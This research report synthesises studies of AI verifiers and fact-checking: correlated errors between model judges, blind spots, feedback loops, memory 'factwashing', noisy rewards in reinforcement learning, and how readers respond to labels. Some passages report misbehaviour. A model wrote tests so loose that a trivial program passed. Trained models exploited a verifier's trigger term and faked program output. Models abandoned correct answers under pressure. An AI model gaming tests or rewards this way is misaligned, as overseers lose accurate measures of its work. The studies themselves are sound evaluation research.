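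Take 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, and a verifier that accepts every true claim and 30% of the false ones. If the checks are independent, each removes 70% of the false claims that remain. After k checks, the share of false claims still standing is

0.3<sup>k</sup>,

which falls exponentially. After five checks, about two of the 1,000 false claims are left, and 99.8% of the claims that passed are true.

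That calculation assumes that every false claim has the same 30% chance of passing each check. But a verifier will catch some false claims almost every time and others almost never. If a is the chance that it accepts a particular false claim, the share of false claims that pass all k checks is the average of a<sup>k</sup> over all of them, which is larger than the kth power of the average a.

The reason is selection. The first check mostly removes false claims with a low a, so the second check faces a harder group than the first did. In Han's example, a averages 30% but varies widely from claim to claim:

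| Check | False claims left if checks are independent | False claims left in Han's example | Share of remaining false claims that this check accepts in Han's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 51% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 62% |
| 4 | 8 | 66 | 69% |
| 5 | 2 | 49 | 74% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 18 | 86% |

After five checks, 49 of the 1,049 remaining claims are false, so 95.3% are true. A calculation that assumes the checks err independently predicts 99.8%. The actual failure rate of 4.7% is about 20 times the predicted rate, and after ten checks the failure rate is about 3,000 times the predicted one.

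In this example, the failure rate eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to k<sup>−b</sup> for k checks, rather than exponentially. The exponent b is larger when false claims that nearly always get through are rarer. Here b is about 1.6, so doubling an already large number of checks divides the failure rate by about three.

A developer can estimate how strongly the checks depend on each other by running the verifier twice on each of a set of known errors. Let m₁ be the share of errors that a single check accepts and m₂ the share that both checks accept. The correlation between the two verdicts is

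(m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)].

In the example, m₁ is 0.3 and m₂ is 0.153, so the correlation is 0.3. If the checks were independent, m₂ would be 0.09 and the correlation would be zero. The test must use errors made by the writer that the verifier will be checking, because errors from another source may have a different pattern.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message, and tested whether the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models, success was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of that gap. Han cites the 64.5% figure to support the assumption of shared errors, but inaccurately describes it as the share of models' self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

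Tsui's results for natural errors fit Han's assumption better. When models were shown their own actual mistakes, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize some of the rest, but in a system that checks its own work, those errors still get through.

### The ceiling, and when more checks do harm

Each extra check in Han's example removes a few more false claims. Extra checks stop helping if the verifier has a blind spot, meaning a class of false claims that it always accepts.

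Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 false claims fall in the blind spot. However many checks the developer adds, those 100 remain alongside the 1,000 true claims. At best, 1,000 of the 1,100 accepted claims are true, or 90.9%. In general, if p is the share of claims that are true before checking and s is the share of false claims in the blind spot, the ceiling is

p / [p + (1 − p)s].

By Bayes' rule, acceptances, no matter how many, can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1/s, which is 10 here.

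A ceiling is hard to measure. Han compared two simulated verifiers, one that always accepts a tenth of false claims and one that accepts the same tenth 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. With five verdicts per claim, the two verifiers looked nearly identical, and it took about 50 to tell them apart.

So far the verifier has accepted every true claim. Real verifiers reject some true claims, and each additional check a claim must pass is another chance to reject it wrongly. In a second example, Han keeps the same false claims but has the verifier accept true claims only 67% of the time on average. The share of accepted claims that are true rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty.

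From the sixth check on, each check removes a larger share of the remaining true claims than of the remaining false ones. By then, most of the false claims left are ones the verifier is likely to accept, and 78% of them pass the sixth check. Few true claims are as likely to be accepted, and only 76% of those left pass. The proportion of true claims among the claims that have passed every check peaks after five checks, when only 181 of the original 1,000 true claims remain.

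When a verifier sometimes rejects true claims, further checks eventually help if claims that pass almost every time are more common among the true claims than among the false ones. If they are more common among the false ones, further checks eventually do harm, even when the first check was clearly useful.

Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. With 4,000 simulated claims and eight verdicts on each, the method predicted that 95.4% of claims accepted by five checks would be true, and 95.3% were. But the simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so it shows that the estimates work when those assumptions hold and is no evidence that real verifiers meet them.

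One experiment on a real model points in the same direction. Pandit and colleagues ran a quick version of the open model gpt-oss-20B many times on the olympiad proofs and took the majority verdict on each step. Using up to 16 runs barely improved on one. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100, so the extra computation was useful, just not as extra votes. (A majority vote is a more forgiving rule than requiring every check to accept, so this isn't a direct test of Han's formulas.)

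### Would a different checker help?

Han advises making the checker differ from the writer in model family, kind of input or source of evidence, instead of adding more similar checks. A different model family is the easiest of these to obtain.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much variety a panel of different models provides, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a verifier does with a claim and a passage. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

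Kohli converted the overlap in the judges' errors into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, that number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)c].

The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges counted as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, the total would not exceed about 2.6, however many judges were added.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel, though identifying the best judge requires labeled examples. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

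Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same family (about 0.44) than between two from different families (about 0.39), and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

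The test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so the majority label may be debatable, and when all nine models reject it, they may not all be wrong. That probably explains part of the result, but not most of it. On the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate test with more clear-cut answers it was worth 1.99.

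A cleverer way of counting votes doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Kohli tested standard alternatives to majority voting, and those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *CARE* proposes a method that tries to separate the quality of an answer from things that sway many judges at once, such as its length or style, but Kohli didn't test it.

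These results and those of Jin and colleagues, who found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models do, can both be right. They seem to conflict because the two experiments make different comparisons. Jin and colleagues compared a model that had written the error with models that hadn't, while Kohli compared judges with each other on sentences that none of them had written. Handing the check to a different model avoids a model's extra leniency toward its own errors, but adding a third or fourth model helps much less. Zhou and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which checking across model families worked particularly well.

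"Family" is a loose term, and brand names are a poor measure of whether two models are independent. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) treats a model before and after its final training as two families because the two versions often behave so differently, whereas Kohli found that models from rival companies make much the same mistakes.

A better measure is how many of the first verifier's misses the second one also misses. In the earlier example, where the first verifier has a blind spot of 100 false claims, a second verifier that accepts 50 of them raises the ceiling from 90.9% to 95.2%, while one that accepts only 10 raises it to 99.0%. These two alternatives might have the same false acceptance rate on an ordinary test. Even fully independent verifiers can accept many false claims if their blind spots are large. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers with independent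 blind spots cut the false acceptance rate from 76% to 40%, but required four times as many checks.

Changing the evidence can help even if the same model writes and checks. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can usefully check its own work. Comparing several attempts shows where they disagree, and the model can then look up or recalculate that point, which it may never have examined while writing. MirageCheck uses disagreement similarly. But the evidence can also cause a shared error. If two unrelated models read the same misprinted birth date, both will accept the wrong age.

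Changing the checking method helps more, because a database lookup or a calculation doesn't depend on how plausible a claim looks. The two-stage reference checker that Kim and colleagues tested searched databases before using a language model.

A checking method has to be independent of the writer in practice. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a program to calculate how an elastic object moves, and also wrote the tests for it. Running code is a very different check from asking a language model for its opinion, but the model had set the permitted error larger than the movement itself, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The program passed the model's tests and then failed all six of the researchers' checks.

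## What a wrong verdict does to the system that acts on it

Another program often acts on a verdict before any person sees it. That program may stop checking, rewrite the answer, store the verdict for later or use it to train a model. A wrong verdict does different damage in each case, and how much depends as much on that program as on the verifier's error rates.

### A false acceptance ends the search for errors

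Suppose a chatbot drafts the false claim from the ambulance example, that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, and the verifier accepts it. The program that receives the verdict publishes supported claims and searches again for the rest, so it publishes this one. If the verifier had abstained, the program would have searched again and might have found the passage saying that the ride is free.

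A later step may still fix a wrong answer that the verifier rejects, but an accepted one leaves the system, so extra rounds of checking and rewriting can let more errors out. In an invented example, a verifier accepts 25% of wrong answers, and a rewriting model fixes one in five of those it rejects. Out of 100 wrong answers, the verifier accepts 25 in the first round, the model fixes 15, and the remaining 60 are checked again. If these rates stay the same in every round, the verifier eventually accepts about 62 of the 100 uncorrected, even though it rejects 75% of the wrong answers in each round.

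Here a single acceptance is enough, whereas in Han's calculations in the previous section a claim had to pass every check. In Jin and colleagues' five-round loop, most of the answers that were wrong at first ended up accepted and still wrong.

### A false rejection makes the system rewrite a correct answer

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide whether a number would be smaller or larger than 93.5 after a short program had run 54 times. The model calculated 93 instead of the correct 87, but its answer, "smaller", was still right, and it kept that answer when a neutral message asked for a final decision. When a different version of the message added that the user was fairly confident the answer was wrong, the model recalculated and got 94, which is on the wrong side of 93.5.

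The message contained no information about the program. A bare "rejected" from a verifier is equally uninformative, and models can react to it similarly. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, using an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They gave the model feedback on each answer regardless of whether the answer was right. When told "wrong", the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, compared with only 3% to 6% when it was neutrally asked to review them. It corrected only about 6% of its mistakes when told "wrong".

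Attributing the rejection to an evaluator made little difference. In the final version of the model, a rejection attributed to an evaluator lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for simply saying that the answer was wrong. Training had made the model more accurate but also easier to talk out of its answers, since the same feedback had lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points at the first stage.

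Whether a rewrite is worth attempting depends on the model that does the rewriting. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a simple condition. Let b be the chance that the current answer is correct, α the chance that a rewrite fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected change in accuracy from one rewrite is

(1 − b)α − bβ,

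which is positive only when b is below α/(α + β).

For the chemistry model, α is about 0.06 and β is between 0.22 and 0.32, which puts the threshold between 16% and 21%, so about four in five rejections would have to be right for sending answers back to help. The invented verifier in the report's first table falls short of this, with only 15 of its 23 rejections right. If the chemistry model rewrote all 23 answers, it would fix about one and break about two. When only 2% of claims are false, just 13% of that verifier's rejections are right, and acting on them would help only if the rewriter almost never broke a correct answer.

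Some rewriters are that careful. Wu and colleagues tested small open models on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, and found that the threshold ranged from 29% to 95%. In a favorable setting, five rewrites raised accuracy on school mathematics from 74.0% to 87.5%, but in a stress test with mismatched prompts, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 11.6%.

The rewriter caused that fall, not the verifier, because the system rewrote every answer five times whatever the verdict. When the system instead stopped as soon as most of eight verdicts accepted an answer, accuracy ended at 69.0%, almost exactly where it had started, so the verifier prevented the fall but the loop brought no real improvement.

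In the recorded rewrites from the stress test, a rewrite turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 55% of the problems, and the verifier then accepted 24% of these rewrites by majority vote. A verifier could therefore make both kinds of error on the same problem, first rejecting a correct answer and then accepting the wrong one that replaced it.

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by estimating α, β and the verifier's error rates, and rewriting only when the formula predicted a gain. In the stress test, this gave an accuracy of 72.2%, not reliably better than leaving every answer alone. With a verifier whose J was 0.03, accuracy fell to 22.3%, compared with 80.3% for no rewriting. A cruder rule, which kept the existing answer unless a rewrite won at least five more of the eight votes, kept accuracy at 79.3% with the same verifier.

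The wording of the feedback may matter too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" flipped four of GPT-5.2's 20 correct answers and none from more compliant models, though 20 answers per model is a small sample. In a further test, criticism of the model's reasoning flipped no correct answers as long as it didn't include a statement that the model had been wrong. That is a reason to send the rewriting model the passage that seems to contradict its answer without the verdict.

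A system can also withhold doubtful feedback. *ExeCRE* (2026), a method for correcting computer code, ignores tests generated from a reference program whose reliability score is below 0.95. Even a harmless rewrite of correct code takes time and money.

Training models to resist changing their answers can also make them worse at correcting mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between giving up a correct answer without new information and correcting a wrong one after seeing evidence. A model that never changed its answers would never give up a correct one, but even a perfect verifier couldn't help it fix its errors.

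### A stored or forwarded verdict loses its doubts

Many AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, keep notes. Because space is limited, a model usually shortens the text before storing it. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes an agent that receives the message "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system stores the statement that Alice was made an administrator on August 3, 2026. A later step reads the note and gives Alice access she should not have.

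The same could easily happen to a verdict. A verifier might return "supported by one passage, probability 0.6, as of February 15, 2026". If the memory system saves only the claim, the next program to read it can't detect that the evidence was thin or that the claim may be out of date. It also can't recheck the passage, because the reference to it wasn't saved.

Kwon calls this loss of doubt and attribution "factwashing" and built a program to detect it. The program compares a note with its source and looks for missing words that mark a denial, condition, hedge, attribution or date. It also looks for conclusions stored without the figures behind them and for totals that no longer add up.

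Kwon tested the program on mem0, a memory system for AI agents, with ten pieces of hearsay. Mem0 stored eight notes, and the program flagged five of them. Mem0 had turned one source, "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", into a flat statement that Alice was promoted around late July or early August 2026, a date the source never mentioned. The program also wrongly flagged one of five notes from confident, well-sourced statements.

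In a separate demonstration, two copies of mem0 received the same hearsay, but the program protected only one of them. An agent that read the unprotected copy granted access, while an agent that read the protected copy referred the request to a person. This was a single demonstration, and mem0's notes vary from run to run.

The program does much worse outside conversational hearsay. When Kwon ran it on 4,800 machine-written sentences from news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of those that all three human annotators had judged free of errors. A news summary often drops "according to the AP" for good reason, and the program treats that as a fault. In business email, only about a third of the notes it flagged were bad. Nearly all the bad notes there contained claims that were simply wrong or invented. Only 2 of 29 had lost a hedge or similar qualification, compared with 11 of 20 in the hearsay conversations.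 (These counts rest on Kwon's own labels, and a second blind pass over 40 of the email notes agreed with the first only 70% of the time.)

Using a language model as the checker didn't solve the problem. On 44 real notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged no good notes but missed 14 of the 20 bad ones, while the word-matching program missed one. The model often explained that a note had preserved the "core fact", which was true, but the fault was in what the note had left out. A safer design might store the verdict, evidence and date in separate fields that no model rewrites.

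Preserving the doubt helps only if the next agent can investigate it. Liu (2026) tested this in *The Civilization Framework* by giving Claude Opus 5 factual questions along with a wrong answer presented as another agent's conclusion. The wrong answers were near misses, such as the date a paper was accepted instead of the date it was received. The model adopted the wrong answer in 54.2% of trials when it had only web search, and in 4.2% when it also had page retrieval and code execution.

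These are the results with web search alone:

| What the model received | Adopted the wrong claim | Accuracy | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim from another agent | 0% | 32.5% | 45.5 |
| Wrong claim at the start | 54.2% | 34.0% | 69.2 |
| The same claim, labeled unverified | 49.5% | 33.5% | 63.6 |
| The same claim, after the model had recorded its own answer | 31.6% | 37.8% | 63.4 |

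The wrong claim hardly changed accuracy, because the model was mostly wrong without it. But the model became much more confident, and it gave the same wrong answer instead of various ones. If several agents received the claim, a program comparing their answers might count their agreement as confirmation.

The third row gives little hope that labels can solve the problem. The label marked the claim as unverified and instructed the model to treat it as a hypothesis, but adoption fell by less than five points. A model that can't open the relevant page has few ways to test a hypothesis.

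Having the model record its own answer first seemed to help more, though the prompts also differed in length and form, which may explain part of the difference. In those trials, the model had recorded 68 correct answers before it saw the wrong claim, and it kept 65 of them. Of its 141 wrong answers, it changed 64 to match the claim. The claim mostly replaced guesses, whereas the chemistry model gave up many correct answers under pressure.

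Liu registered the experiment in advance but reports the results as exploratory because the model exceeded its allotted number of tool calls in 15.5% of trials, above the registered limit of 5%. Liu also deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those that the model couldn't answer from memory and whose answers didn't appear on the first page of search results. The 54.2% therefore can't be applied to ordinary questions, but the 50-point gap between the two sets of tools is hard to dismiss.

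### A verdict used as a reward teaches the model what the verifier accepts

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to the same question and a verifier gives each a score of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A wrong verdict during training affects every answer the model writes afterwards.

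The model can tolerate a surprising number of errors if they are random. A correct answer scores 1 with probability 1 − R, where R is the false rejection rate, and a wrong answer scores 1 with probability A, the false acceptance rate. The average advantage of a correct answer is therefore 1 − R − A, which is J. With a perfect verifier, the advantage is 1. If A and R are both 40%, correct answers score 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so correct answers still have an advantage of 0.2. Over many questions, the random errors largely cancel out.

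Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for a common training method that also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then in their simplified model p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Every factor except J is positive while the model gives some right and some wrong answers, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero the model improves, at zero it drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. A smaller positive J slows learning without changing where it ends. If the model never gives a correct answer, p is 1 and nothing changes, because the verifier has nothing right to reward.

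*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model learned despite many wrong rewards. The researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that correct answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. When the researchers flipped the rewards on 50% of the questions, where J is zero, the model learned nothing.

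The theory describes unlimited training, but real training runs are finite. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues on Python programming, models trained at a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when false rejections were more common and 14.6 when false acceptances were, compared with 20.8 for clean training. Some models are also more fragile than the theory predicts. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4.

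### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answer, they could start with a perfect verifier and add one kind of error at a time. Some verifiers made mistakes at random. Others always accepted answers that were close enough, or that contained a particular word.

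The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
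| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two words had such different effects because they came with different kinds of answers. The polite word usually appeared at the start of an otherwise normal solution, so the model kept doing arithmetic, though there was less pressure on it to improve. The programming term appeared in answers laid out as computer code, so the model learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output.

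A high J does not rule this out. In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers, 20 correct and 80 wrong. Five of the wrong ones contain the programming term. The verifier accepts those five and the 20 correct answers, so its false acceptance rate is 6%, its false rejection rate is zero, and J is 0.94, close to its maximum of 1. But answers containing the term always score 1, while the other 95 average only 0.21. Writing the term is also much easier than doing the sum correctly, so training reinforces it on every question. Once every answer contains the term, the false acceptance rate is 100% and J is zero. All answers then score the same, so training on these scores does not push the model back to arithmetic.

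A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, but it trains the model better. The model can't make a lucky acceptance more likely, so it can reliably raise its score only by answering correctly.

The two groups of findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the verifier's errors. Rad and colleagues predict slower learning, assuming that an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Egashira and colleagues let the error depend on something else in the answer, which the model could change. In that case, J describes the verifier only at the moment it is measured, and training can lower it. A verifier tested before training, on answers that rarely contain the feature that triggers errors, may look nearly perfect.

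Egashira and colleagues also trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases from bad answers caused collapse. Phrases from good answers usually stalled progress, and rare phrases from bad answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

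Cutting a verifier's error rate can even make training results worse. Training stalled when a verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer. Halving that range, so that the verifier accepted only near misses that were too high or only those that were too low, made results worse still, especially for OLMo. The model probably learned to err in the direction the verifier accepted.

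False rejections are usually less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them. In one test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. The model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. It would be worse if the verifier rejected every answer on some subject, since no change of style would help.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors in October 2026 and also concluded that an error's structure matters more than its rate. The same is true of faults that nobody planted. In one study that used a language model as the verifier, 94% of the trained model's outputs became a generic opening phrase that the verifier tended to accept. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

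Some patterned errors fall between these extremes because the model can't trigger them. If the answer key repeats mistakes the model already makes, training reinforces them, but the model has no trick that works on every question. In one study in the review, such wrong labels lowered the score by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

### What this means for fact-checking

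Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a model trained on fact-checking verdicts.

The difference between the fields probably puts fact-checking at a disadvantage. A mathematics verifier can often compare an answer with a key, and it typically errs by rejecting a correct answer in an unusual format. On one mathematics test in the review, a rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. Fact-checking has no complete answer key, so its verifiers are usually language models, and their false acceptances often follow a pattern. For example, some accept a claim because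 a passage is about the right subject. A model could learn to write claims that resemble commonly retrieved pages, or claims too vague for any passage to contradict.

The closest evidence in the review comes from training on medical questions, where a language model judged each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. A better verifier can therefore help, but one that scores well before training may not stay accurate during it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

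In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier once every ten training steps also prevented most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. A few lines of code can check sums perfectly, but the nearest equivalent for factual claims is a human fact-checker, who could not keep up with a training run at that rate.

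## How far people believe a verdict, a label or a citation

A program acts on a wrong verdict because its developers wrote it to, but a person can doubt the verdict, ignore it or look the claim up. It is hard to say how often people do, because researchers have measured different things and tend to call them all trust. Some ask people how much they trust a system, and others ask whether they believe a claim or would share it. A few record behavior, such as opening a source or giving a wrong answer after reading a wrong explanation.

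Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong. A high score on a trust questionnaire doesn't prove overreliance, because someone can trust a system that is usually right and still catch its mistakes.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on political headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, who later ran the PolitiFact study, tested whether an AI's verdicts help people tell true news from false. They showed 2,159 people in the US the same 40 real political headlines, 20 true and 20 false. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. The researchers separated the questions because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

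Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click to reveal the answer, and some saw fact-checks written by a person.

The answers came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when the experiment was run in March 2023. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, which is the 90% that people usually quote from this study, and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false and abstaining on 13. Its false acceptance rate was therefore zero and its false rejection rate 20%. That gives a J of 0.8, which is less impressive than it looks because the model abstained on 15 of the 40 headlines.

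The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers than among people who saw none. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1, so the answers may have done no harm, but they didn't help much. Discernment in sharing hardly changed.

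The averages don't show that the effects depended on what ChatGPT had answered. The table gives the change, in percentage points, among people who saw every answer.

| Headline and ChatGPT's answer | Headlines | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | no clear change | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | no clear change | no clear change |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | no clear change |
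| False, called false | 18 | no clear change | no clear change |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

The two clear effects on belief account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. A 12.8-point drop in belief on four of the 20 true headlines lowers the average for true headlines by 2.6 points. A 9.1-point rise on two of the 20 false headlines raises the average for false headlines by 0.9. But these effects come from only six headlines, and another six might have given quite different numbers.

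The rise in the last row is odd, because an abstention isn't supposed to favor either side. The wording may explain this. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote that an event was possible and then added that it had no information about whether the event had happened. A hurried reader could easily remember only that the event was possible.

The human-written fact-checks worked much better, raising discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. The experiment can't show that this was because people listen to humans and not to machines, since participants in this condition knew only that they would see fact-checking information, not that a person had written it. The human-written checks also opened with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, and the researchers collected these responses a year later than the others. Most of the gain came from true headlines, where belief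 rose by 15.6 points. ChatGPT seldom had a definite answer on those headlines. An automated verifier that was as accurate and as plain might have done as well, which would fit the more recent experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in which chatbots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate.

Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them, 36.7 out of 40 on average, and the rest opened an average of 7.5. People who opened an answer that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who hadn't looked. Reading the verdict presumably didn't cause this difference. The comparison is largely between the two groups, and those who opened most answers may have been more credulous from the start or may have hoped that ChatGPT would agree with them. Still, seeing a correct verdict did not bring their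 belief down to the level of people who hadn't seen it.

### What people infer from a missing label

A label can also affect belief in claims that don't carry one. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand reported that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. They named this the implied truth effect. According to *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), some people assumed that a headline without a label was accurate.

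That assumption is reasonable if somebody has checked every claim. The invented verifier in the report's first table catches 75% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If it checks 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and labels the ones it rejects, 770 remain unlabeled and 50 of those (6.5%) are false. A missing label is then good evidence that a claim is true. But if it checks only 100 of the claims, picked at random, it labels 23, and 185 of the remaining 977 (19%) are false. A missing label is now almost no evidence, because 20% of the claims were false to begin with, yet the reader sees much the same page with fewer warnings.

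Most real systems are closer to the second case. On X, few of the posts that Wack and Warren studied displayed a Community Note, so the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is accurate. The same problem can arise within a chatbot answer if a verifier highlights only some sentences, because a sentence without a highlight may have passed the check or may never have been checked.

One remedy is to label true items as well. *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023) cites the effect as a reason to balance warnings between fake and real news. In the headline experiment, most of the benefit of the human-written checks came from labeling true headlines. But unless the verifier has a low false acceptance rate, it will label many false items "true".

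How strongly warnings affect people is less settled than the name "implied truth effect" suggests. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* cites studies in which warnings on individual items had no effect and others in which they backfired. It also describes a comparison, using headlines about Donald Trump, in which a general warning about misinformation made people doubt true headlines too, but corrections of specific headlines did not.

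### Who seems to have checked, and what readers already believed

Many platforms tell readers whether a person or a machine made the check. Liao, Lee and colleagues tested whether that matters in *When an AI Says It Is False* (2026). They showed 291 US adults six news headlines in simulated social media posts, with labels attributing the verdict to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Each label pointed to contradicting evidence or suspicious wording, or gave no reason.

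Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* found that participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. They assumed that a machine is objective and precise, which raised their trust, and that it lacks human judgment, which lowered it. The researchers think that these assumptions cancel out, and that this explains why earlier comparisons gave inconsistent results. Participants doubted the machine's judgment more when its label said it had weighed evidence, even though they understood that label better than the one about wording.

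The experiment split 291 people across six versions, with only about 49 in each, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how much people said they trusted labels marking a post as false, which doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong label.

Readers' existing views also affect how far they believe a correction. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 1,372 people read a piece of misinformation about gun control and then a correction from an automated fact-checker. In the first study, people differed widely in how accurate they assumed the fact-checker was. The more the misinformation fitted their existing views, the more they still believed it after the correction. In the second study, the researchers told people how accurate the fact-checker was. Prior beliefs mattered a good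 deal when the stated accuracy was 67%, and less when it was 97%.

Amaddio and colleagues describe these reactions as biased, but I think Bayes' rule would justify some of this. Suppose one reader thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and another thinks 30%. If the fact-checker is right 67% of the time, on true and false claims alike, a rejection about doubles the odds that the claim is false. The readers should move to 82% and 17%, still far apart. If it is right 97% of the time, the odds rise about 32-fold, and the readers should end at 22% and 1%. A less accurate fact-checker should change people's beliefs less. Unfortunately, this means that when a mediocre fact-checker discloses its accuracy honestly, its correct rejections are least persuasive to the readers who most strongly believe the false claim.

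The corrections in these studies were right, so the studies measured resistance to correct verdicts, which is the opposite of overreliance. Both problems can exist in the same population. Making all verdicts more persuasive will tend to reduce resistance but worsen overreliance, and making them all less persuasive will tend to do the reverse.

### References raise trust even when one of them is broken

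Readers may see no verdict, only something that suggests a claim has been checked, such as a link to a source. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how links affect trust in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The researchers had collected the answers from Google's AI search that January. All six groups saw the same text, and only what surrounded it differed.

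Adding references to an answer raised people's trust in it by 0.09 points and their willingness to share it by 0.12, both small effects. The trust score was the average of five ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7, for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. In 500 random reshuffles of the group assignments, differences that large came up about 3% of the time for trust and 4% for sharing, so the effects are probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

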